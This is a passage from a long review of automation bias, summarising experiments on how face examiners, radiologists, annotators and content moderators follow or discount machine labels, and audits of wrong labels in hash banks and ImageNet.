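The labels in these experiments were wrong much more often than a good system's would be. In experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Carragher and Hancock gave people more accurate advice from a simulated face-recognition system, whose answers followed those of a real program with a few errors added. People matched faces more accurately with its help than without it, but on average they did worse than the system would have done alone. According to Pearson and colleagues' summary, people overturned some of the system's correct answers and failed to overturn its mistakes.

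In a later online experiment in the same line of research, 160 people judged 40 pairs of faces by themselves and another 40 with the system's advice, knowing that it was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82% to 91% with the advice, but they would have scored 95% by accepting every answer. The system made two errors in the 40 pairs. The average participant corrected about 1.1 of them but overturned about 2.6 of the 38 correct answers. Human review therefore added more errors than it removed, as the earlier inequality predicts when a less accurate reviewer checks a very accurate machine.

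People in this experiment trusted the system too little on most pairs and too much on the pairs where it was wrong. More trust would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The 130 participants who said they trusted the system gained more from its help than the 30 who didn't, but they corrected fewer of its errors. Fifteen people got every pair right with the system's help, so a person and a machine can do better together than the machine alone. Those who did best with help tended to be good at matching faces already.

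### Scores beside the candidates

Many police systems show a score next to each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka, at Towson University, tested whether such scores influence people choosing from a list. Their 149 participants were American adults who worked online as mock examiners. In one task, they compared a surveillance picture of an armed robber with three men whom face-recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers had actually found the men, all presumably innocent, through reverse image searches. The researchers randomly assigned them scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how much each man resembled the robber, from 1 to 7, and then picked one of the men or "none of them".

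The scores affected the ratings. The man with a score of 98 got an average rating of 4.21, the man with 90 got 3.58 and the man with 84 got 3.20. But the scores had no clear effect on whom people picked, although Stewart and Kukucka had predicted one. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, 34.5% chose the man with the highest score, 31.8% the man with the middle score and 33.6% the man with the lowest. With 110 choices, each share is uncertain by plus or minus about nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

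Biographical details did change the choices. In a second task, with a different robber and three other men, the researchers randomly described one man as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the robbery and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with the criminal record. More than a quarter chose the man who had been in prison, although he could not have committed the robbery. The details affected the similarity ratings less than the scores did, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance.

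The experiment can't establish why the similarity scores changed participants' ratings while the biographies changed their choices. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number does. They also point out that the men in the score task were white and those in the biography task were Black, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to match, and harder judgements are easier to bias. Participants who saw a similarity score before giving a similarity rating may also have partly copied the number, without changing their minds about who the robber was.

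In the first task, 73.8% of the participants picked an innocent man. No group chose from the same list without scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores contributed to this figure. Participants believed that software had proposed all three men as possible matches, and this belief alone may have led many of them to assume that the robber was on the list. A detective can face the same situation when the culprit isn't in the gallery that the software searches.

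A peer reviewer of Stewart and Kukucka's paper objected that each participant made only one decision in each task, that no list contained the culprit, and that the analysis included people who had failed the attention check. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on the check, which used six simple statements about what they had seen. People who didn't notice a score can't have followed it, so inattention may have hidden an effect of the scores on participants' choices.

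### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

People might follow a colleague's advice just as readily as a machine's, so none of this shows that they give machines special weight. Howard and colleagues tested this by telling some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that the same labels came from a person. Beforehand, 18% of volunteers said they didn't trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8% for computers. Yet the increase in false matches with a "same" label, compared with a "different" label, was almost the same for both sources, at 8.7 percentage points for the computer and 8.3 for the person.

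Pearson and colleagues reached a similar result with a different task. Their 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a real photograph or an AI-generated image. Each face came with advice, supposedly from an AI system or from people, and the advice was right exactly half the time. On average, participants agreed with the AI advice on 48.4 faces and with the human advice on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .37).

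Pearson and colleagues also found that people agreed with correct advice more often than with wrong advice, on 30.3 of 40 faces against 17.3. They take this as a sign that people used the advice strategically. But people who ignored the advice would show a similar pattern, because they would often reach the right answer by themselves. In earlier research, people who judged such faces without advice were right 67% of the time. At that rate, they would agree with about 27 of 40 correct pieces of advice and 13 of 40 wrong ones. People who were given advice agreed with about four more correct pieces and four more wrong ones than this baseline. This looks more like a general tendency to follow the advice than an ability to tell good advice from bad, and it would explain why overall accuracy stayed at 66%.

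Pearson and colleagues found that, among people who received AI advice, those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. They found no such link among people who received human advice, and suggest that AI may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. However, they report no direct test of whether the link differs between the two groups, and finding it in only one group doesn't show that it does.

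If people follow human and machine verdicts about equally, a second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's verdict isn't independent either. A colleague's label would influence them about as much as the machine's.

### From the laboratory to the job

Apart from Dror's fingerprint examiners, the people who received advice in these experiments were students or other members of the public. Specialist examiners may take weeks over one comparison and tend to be more cautious than novices. But many people who use face recognition at work are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training in it. Experiments on students may show how such users respond to advice better than experiments on examiners would.

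The participants also had little at stake. Pearson and colleagues paid everyone £5 regardless of how well they did, and no one in any of these experiments risked sending an innocent person to jail. This might have made participants more careless than a police officer would be. But an officer, unlike a student, may be under pressure to find a suspect. Most participants made a few dozen judgements or fewer, so they had little opportunity to learn how far to trust the advice.

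The experiments differ most from real work in how often the advice is wrong. A quarter of the definite labels were wrong in Fysh and Bindemann's first two experiments, and half were wrong in the experiments by Howard and Pearson and their colleagues. By contrast, the European border agency expected e-gates to accept an impostor in only about 0.1% of cases. Research on rare targets suggests that supervisors would miss a larger share of errors this rare. In a police search, however, nearly every candidate is the wrong person.

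Passport checks are an extreme case of rare targets. White and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The staff in their study checked about 60 lists a day, so an officer would handle a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. In the experiment, however, White and colleagues put the applicant on half of the lists because they had little time with the staff.

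## Experiments with radiologists

Most people who received machine advice in the face-matching experiments had no training in the task. Radiologists train for years to judge medical images, so experiments with them can help show whether expertise protects people from following a machine's mistakes.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Radiologists have used image-recognition software for decades. One type, computer-aided detection, marks areas of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that may contain cancer. A reader looks at the whole image and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported that readers missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. *The message matters* describes the same pattern in other experiments. People miss fewer cancers when the software marks the right place. When it marks the wrong place or nothing,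 they miss more than they would without it.

According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a misplaced mark draws attention to one area, so people search the rest of the image less, and it may also change how they judge something they have already found. In one experiment, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software's mark was wrong, but the same laboratory did not find this in all its experiments.

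Such an influence is harder to show in ordinary screening images. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a study of mammograms from two screening centres, including 315 cancers and 861 normal cases. Readers' decisions to recall a woman were strongly related to the software's marks, even in the normal cases. But the software may have marked features that the readers would have found suspicious without it.

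American hospitals adopted the software widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recounts these findings in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and attributes them partly to how radiologists read images alongside the software.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

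| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half wrong. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the trade magazine Inside Precision Medicine. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

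All the radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without them. If those 12 were harder than the others, the wrong suggestions caused less of the drop than the table implies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

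### Too little weight on the machine

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists used a slider to report how likely each condition was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw predictions from a real AI program, which gave a probability for each condition.

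Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions closed about 18% of the average gap between the radiologists' answers and its own, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the program was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the program was uncertain.

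To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence. In a simplified form, their model is:

reported odds = O^d × L^b

O is the odds of disease the radiologist would give without the program. L is how many times more likely the program's prediction is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. The exponents d and b are the weights on the two sources, and both should equal 1 if the sources are independent. The estimates were 0.88 for d and 0.26 for b.

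Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the program's prediction is nine times as likely if the patient has the disease as if not. If the radiologist's assessment and the prediction are independent, the chance should rise to 69%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the program's prediction "automation neglect". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental study of AI recommendations, also found it.

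In their model, giving the program too little weight loses some of its benefit but can't by itself make a radiologist less accurate. Accuracy can fall when the radiologist treats the prediction as separate evidence even though it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the program gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the average, a radiologist with the estimated weights would treat it as further evidence of disease and raise the estimate to about 59%. But if the program's 30% is based on the same shadow, the radiologist has already counted that evidence and should perhaps lower the estimate.

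### How both findings can hold

Dratsch and colleagues studied the effect of wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues compared how much all the advice, most of it useful, influenced radiologists with how much it should have. A radiologist can give advice too little weight in general and still make a mistake by following it. In the example above, the program's prediction should have raised the radiologist's estimate to 69% but raised it only to 34%. If the radiologist orders more tests whenever the chance exceeds 30%, even this smaller increase changes the decision, which is a mistake if the patient is healthy.

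The displays differed too. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished answer on the scale they had to use themselves, so they could copy it, while Agarwal's saw a probability and could move part of the way towards it. Their introductions to the machine may also have mattered. Dratsch's group began with ten correct suggestions in a row, then saw planted errors in 30% of cases. Agarwal's group received figures on the program's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and saw only the program's natural mistakes.

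Incentives probably don't explain much of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues offered randomly chosen radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the offer had no significant effect. Neither study varied the display or the error rate separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how a commercial product's mistakes affected the people using it. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help and again at least six weeks later with the software. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm. The readers' median detection rate for those 14 cancers fell from 71% without the software to 39% with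 it.

The false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those healthy cases without the software and 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one normal mammogram on which the software had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without the software, but only two did so with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

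The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. They all read the images without the software first, so some of the change may have come from reading them a second time. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second on the missed cancers, 0.44 instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in detection.

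Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that false alarms swayed beginners. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI software. Of the places that the software falsely marked, the three beginners dismissed 63% as certainly normal when reading without it, but only 23% when they saw its marks. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, which could be due to chance, and for the three very experienced ones it stayed at 63%. The beginners also benefited most from the software, finding every real aneurysm with it and 69% without it.

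Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them. A radiologist can therefore act on a label without believing it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports similar behavior among trainees in simulated breast-imaging cases. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI estimate was wrong but the trainee graded the image correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's care to follow the estimate.

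A pathologist can make the same mistake as an AI without deferring to it. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI. Counting each invasive cancer once for every pathologist who examined it, there were 312 readings. The pathologists missed the cancer in about 54 readings without AI and 35 with it. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35, but the same pathologist had found it without AI in only five of the 19. The other 14 look more like mistakes the pathologist would have made anyway.

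### How far experience protects

In most of these experiments, wrong advice misled both beginners and experienced readers, but it misled beginners more. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane's group in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered ratings in 36.1% of cases, ranging from 41.7% for the least experienced to 30.0% for the most experienced. When they gave their own rating first, they wrongly changed it to match the AI in 33.9% of cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students.

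The groups in these comparisons were often tiny. Pesapane's experiment had only two radiologists at each level and Kim's had three, so one unusually sceptical person could change the result. A later analysis of Agarwal and colleagues' much larger sample found that experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI. Another analysis found that radiologists gained more if they judged their own ability accurately. That makes sense, since someone choosing between two conflicting answers needs to know how reliable each is.

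### Radiologists who discount the machine at work

In hospitals, radiologists may also trust software too little. DOTmed, a medical-equipment news site, reports on a trial with about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, where software examined mammograms as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. Clinicians recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the software had flagged. According to DOTmed, the software identified cancer at a higher rate, so false alarms do not seem to justify this difference. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers, who think that this behaviour may lead trials to underestimate the benefit of AI.

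This reluctance may fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The share of flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully, and agreement rates alone can't show which. Heavier workloads may also have contributed, since the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patient deaths did not change, but deaths are a crude measure of accuracy because many mistakes in reading scans aren't fatal.

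### From hospitals to police and platforms

Judging by the radiologists' results, training alone is unlikely to stop police officers or moderators from following wrong labels. Many of them have less training in their task than a radiologist, and they may have less time. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study spent almost three minutes on each patient, while a moderator may have only a few seconds for a post.

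Detectives who use face recognition software probably also risk counting the same evidence twice. A detective who sees a face match and then thinks the two faces look alike has judged the same pictures as the software. By contrast, the patient's clinical history was evidence the program had not used, and giving it to the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study brought their answers about 4% closer to the experts' opinion.

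The increase in missed cancers is less relevant to moderation. Radiologists look at every image, marked or not, whereas moderators mostly see posts that software or users have already flagged, so their typical mistake is to confirm a false flag. The evidence on this is mixed, since false flags swayed Kim's beginners but not Taib's experienced readers.

Hospitals also have better ways of finding out who was right. Taib and colleagues could check the mammograms against laboratory results or three years of follow-up. This feedback is still incomplete, because doctors mostly run further tests on patients whose scans looked suspicious, so they learn more about false alarms than about missed disease. Moderators are likely to learn more about the harmful posts they miss, because other users may complain about them. They will seldom learn that they removed a harmless post, because the user would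 have to appeal and somebody would have to tell the moderator the result.

The consequences of a false flag differ too. If a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, she can have another test before anyone treats her for cancer, whereas an arrest or account closure harms the person immediately, before any further check.

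## Experiments with content moderators and data annotators

Data annotators, like content moderators, check machine labels in large numbers. They label texts or pictures for research or for training AI, and many now start from a label that software proposes and change it only if they think it is wrong. This saves time but makes the quality of the work harder to judge. Researchers often measure quality by how much annotators agree, but as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop*, annotators who have seen the same suggestion may agree only because they all followed it.

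### Checking an AI's reading of emissions tables

Beck and colleagues ran the randomised experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* uses as its main example of automation bias. Their 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, read tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports and did not moderate any content. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had already established the right answers, which is rarely possible when the question is whether a post is hateful.

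Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all incorrect for the others. Only the remaining seven tables, with four incorrect suggestions and three correct ones, counted towards the results. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The researchers also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth.

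Participants who had to enter the correct value rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as one would expect of people saving effort, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = .028). This difference is doubtful because it disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics, although the difference in corrections remained.

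Accuracy did not suffer, even though most of the suggestions were wrong. One possible reason is that people who have to find the correct value sometimes discover that it is the one already on the screen.

Whether such a requirement helps depends on how many suggestions are right. Suppose people accept 3 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still rises by two points on a set of four wrong suggestions and three right ones. They must then also accept almost 9 points more of the right ones. The same changes would raise accuracy by more than seven points in a moderation queue where 90% of flags are correct, but lower it by more than two points in a queue where only 5% are. The effect also depends on which answer takes more work. Moderators have a reason to confirm flags if they must write a justification to dismiss them, and a reason to dismiss flags if they must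 name the broken rule to confirm them.

### Attitudes to AI and early errors

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who had not taken the survey, more than half the total, performed much like those who favoured AI.

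Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably. But the mix of suggestions favoured anyone inclined to say "incorrect". Rejecting all seven without reading the tables would have scored 57%, and accepting them all 43%. The sceptics may simply have needed less evidence to reject a suggestion, much as the face-matching volunteers required more resemblance to declare a match after seeing a "different" label. If 95% of the suggestions had been right, the same scepticism might have made them less accurate than the enthusiasts.

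The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the other seven, although there was a hint in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment that a good record makes people less watchful. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have checked each table afresh. Three tables may also have been too few to have an effect. According to Beck and colleagues' description of the procedure, participants received no feedback, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious.

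Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Moderators' mistakes may often be of this last kind, since platforms' rules also contain definitions and exceptions. The bonus did not affect accuracy, perhaps because it was small or participants were already doing their best.

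No group in the experiment read the tables without suggestions, so it's impossible to tell how many mistakes the suggestions caused or to estimate a deference rate like the one from the face-matching experiments.

### One recommendation or arguments for and against several

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and to ask those users for a substantiated explanation. Users have to decide which law a post may break, which is hard without legal training. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two ways an AI assistant could help.

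In one experiment, 450 people in Germany saw a simulated social-media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. The illegal posts were based on German court cases about hate speech, incitement, banned symbols and drug sales. A third of the participants had no assistance. Another third saw one legal category highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it. The rest saw no highlighted category but could read arguments for and against several. Each participant who had assistance received correct assistance on one illegal post and incorrect assistance on the other.

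| | One recommended category | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct category when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments chose the correct category far more often, even though the researchers had given the wrong category stronger arguments. The gain was smallest when the AI proposed a legally irrelevant category, because fewer people accepted such an obvious mistake even without arguments. Plausible mistakes, such as proposing incitement for a case of hate speech, misled people the most.

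When the AI was right, people who saw arguments did 4.7 percentage points worse, but this difference could be due to chance. With 150 people in each group, the margin of error is about eight points either way. If the measured differences are accurate, showing arguments produces more correct reports overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. With a more accurate AI, the single recommendation would produce more correct reports and also save about half a minute per report.

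Choosing a better category didn't improve the rest of the report. People who saw arguments explained their reasons no better than people who saw a recommendation or had no assistance. They also didn't propose milder action when the AI suggested an overly broad category. In that situation, 92% of them chose a severe measure, compared with 81% of those who saw a recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance. An interface that makes people think harder about a label may therefore not make the penalty more proportionate.

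These participants played the role of ordinary users who report posts, not the moderators who decide what to do about them. They spent more than three minutes on a report. A moderator who has only seconds could not read arguments for and against several laws, and might look only at which side had more text.

### Deciding in advance where to trust a model

A person can also decide when to trust a model before it starts work, instead of checking its labels one at a time. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this "conditional delegation" in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. In their version, a moderator searches past comments for a word, checks how well a model labels the comments containing it, and decides whether to trust the model on that word. The system then reports a comment only if it contains a trusted word and the model labels it toxic. Reddit moderators already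 write keyword rules, but those rules catch every comment containing the word, including harmless ones.

The idea works because a model can be reliable on one kind of comment and poor on another. Lai and colleagues' model, trained on Wikipedia comments, was good at detecting when "you" was part of an insult on that site, whereas a rule that flagged every comment containing "you" would be useless.

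Lai and colleagues tested the method on 240 online workers, who were not moderators. Each had to choose at least ten words. Some worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and others with Reddit comments, which did not. Even when the model flagged only the Reddit comments it was most confident about, just 58% of its flags were correct.

On both sets of comments, combining the workers' rules with the model produced more precise flags than the model alone. On Wikipedia, the combination also beat plain keyword rules written by other workers, but on Reddit the keyword rules did at least as well. The method also gains precision by leaving some comments unflagged, and in the experiment nobody reviewed toxic comments that contained none of the chosen words.

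Showing some workers a list of the words that most often influenced the model made the Reddit results worse. These workers tended to choose words from the list, which included a common swear word that usually signalled an attack in Wikipedia comments but often appeared in harmless Reddit comments. Their rules were less precise than plain keyword rules. People can evidently defer to a machine when deciding how far to trust it, as well as when checking its individual labels. Lai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on a model more for unfamiliar material, where it was less accurate.

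The most realistic evidence in the paper is an anecdote. Lai and colleagues had deployed a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where it reported comments to the moderators. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it wrongly flagged too many comments. This looks more like the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley attributed to false alarms than like automation bias.

### The "algorithmic compliance effect"

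Papers on moderation sometimes treat deference as an established fact about moderators. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) write in *Power Echoes* that human moderators tend to rely too much on algorithmic suggestions, which they call the "algorithmic compliance effect". They support this by citing a 2023 study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, which was about decisions in the public sector.

That study gives the claim little support. In its first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction was attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither this experiment nor a second one produced evidence of automation bias. This agrees with the face-matching experiments, in which people followed human and machine advice about equally. Participants could still have followed the algorithm too readily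 if they did the same with the human expert.

In the second experiment, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. If moderators behave the same way, they will be most likely to confirm a false flag when it fits a prejudice about the person who posted, a pattern that average deference rates would not show.

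Li and colleagues ran an experiment on disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They recruited 50 people, most of them long-standing users of such platforms, to judge which side was more credible. Some participants judged alone, while others also saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually written the suggestions using the verdicts and reasons of the platform's volunteer reviewers. People who judged alone tended to favour whichever side used the language of power, for example by citing platform rules. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but strengthened or introduced a few.

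Because the suggestions always followed the volunteers' verdict, the experiment did not test how people respond to deliberately wrong advice. The comparison group saw no suggestion, so the results also can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of reading a well-argued opinion. In interviews, Li and colleagues noticed that participants often treated suggestions that mentioned rules or authorities as verified evidence. A language model that writes fluent reasons for its labels could have the same effect on a moderator.

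### Language models that comment on a draft

A language model can also give feedback after a person has formed a view. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) tested this in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*. They asked 893 people to write short notes adding context to political posts, as users of X do in Community Notes. The writers then revised their notes after receiving feedback from GPT-4 that supported, restated or argued against what they had written. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes.

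Feedback made the notes more helpful on average, and counterarguments produced the largest improvement. But writers were less likely to engage with counterarguments, and those who did may have been more open-minded or diligent than the rest. The model proposed no label that a writer could simply accept, so the experiment provides little evidence about deference to labels. Like Sekwenz and colleagues' more successful interface, it gave people something to argue with. By contrast, when Pesapane's radiologists gave their own rating first, the AI then gave a rating that they could copy.

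### Moderators at work

None of these experiments measured how employed moderators respond to wrong labels while working under a quota. *Venire* (2024) comes closer to real work, because community moderators used its software on real cases while thinking aloud. The software learns from records of past decisions to find cases on which moderators are likely to disagree, and sends these to a panel. It does not tell moderators whether a post breaks the rules. Moderators felt more confident resolving difficult cases this way, but that does not show that their decisions were more accurate. The study also did not plant false labels to test whether moderators would catch them.

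Results from online workers may exaggerate how easily professionals follow a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias. The difference may come from training in decision-making, or from the kind of person who joins an academy. The results for passport officers and radiologists described earlier suggest that not every profession gains such protection from its work.

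Time pressure probably makes people defer more to machine labels. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time. Their own participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, and Li and colleagues advised theirs to judge only ten disputes a day, so neither group seems to have been rushed. Beck and colleagues also warn that the effort of making corrections may matter more in a longer task than theirs. A moderator near the end of a shift, with a quota to meet and a form to fill in for every rejected flag, would have both reasons to confirm the machine's label.

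A platform could measure how machine labels affect its moderators' decisions without a laboratory. It could hide the label on a random share of the posts in its queue and compare the same moderators' decisions with and without it.

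## Audits of stored labels in hash banks and training sets

When a reviewer confirms a wrong flag and the organisation stores the label in a hash bank or training data, software can repeat the mistake many times without anyone looking again. Auditors can look for these errors by checking the stored labels.

### One cartoon in a hash bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Facebook removed it because it matched an image in a hash bank for criminal organisations. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains that a human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree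 to add an image, so either both made the same mistake or the procedure was not followed.

The software also removed other copies of the cartoon. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won. But reviewers ruled only on individual posts, so the image stayed in the bank after a successful appeal and could match further copies. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team at Meta, but a month later nobody had re-examined the image. The Oversight Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-examining it. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only after the case reached the Board.

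Nearly all the reviewers who handled the appeals judged the cartoon correctly, so deference was not the main problem. Their corrections didn't reach the bank, much as cancelling the gun alert at Kenwood High School didn't stop the police. The user whose case the Oversight Board took up lost the appeal when Meta dropped its original reason for the removal but upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

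Meta counted the removals but barred the Oversight Board from publishing the total. The 215 appeals are therefore a minimum for the number of people affected, since others may not have appealed.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that Meta expected more of its teams to adopt. It pauses action on a banked image after a small number of successful appeals, provided they are a reasonable share of all appeals, so that reviewers can look at the image again. They can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents future false matches. For some banks, Meta selects heavily appealed images for possible re-review within 48 hours. But Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would be confusing without context.

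A circuit breaker would help most when copies appear gradually. Some banks also scan posts already on the platform, so one wrong entry could remove thousands of them before anyone appeals. Meta would then have to find and restore those posts as well as correct the bank.

### A hash list with very few errors

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains a list of hashes of child sexual abuse images for online services. In late 2023, moderators from an outside company, Concentrix, reviewed each of the 538,922 images and videos on the list twice. They concluded that all but 59, or about one in 9,000, met the federal legal definition.

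The moderators used the centre's review system and protocols, although their site director, quoted in NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, said they judged the files without the centre's direction. They may have missed some errors, because people tend to overlook things that are very rare. But even if they had missed nine errors for every one they found, only about 0.1% of the list would be wrong. So the cartoon doesn't show that hash banks are generally full of errors.

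An audit like this can count the stored errors but can't show who was harmed. One of the 59 files may never have matched anything, while another may have matched thousands of uploads. To find out, auditors would also need records of the matches, the actions that followed and any appeals. If several companies use the same list, each holds only some of these records. The US digital-rights group CDT (2022) noted in its comment on the cartoon case that Meta takes part in a shared hash database for terrorist content, though CDT thought the cartoon probably didn't qualify for it. Checking stored images also can't detect errors in the matching software, such as the similarity-matching failure at the chat platform Discord.

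### How ImageNet got its labels

Wrong labels can also spread through the data that developers use to train and test classifiers. The best-studied example is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its creators searched for each class by name on several image search engines and gave a result for "whippet dog", for example, the proposed label "whippet". Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then saw a description of a whippet and a grid of photographs, and selected every photograph that contained one. If a convincing majority selected a photograph, ImageNet's creators kept it under that label.

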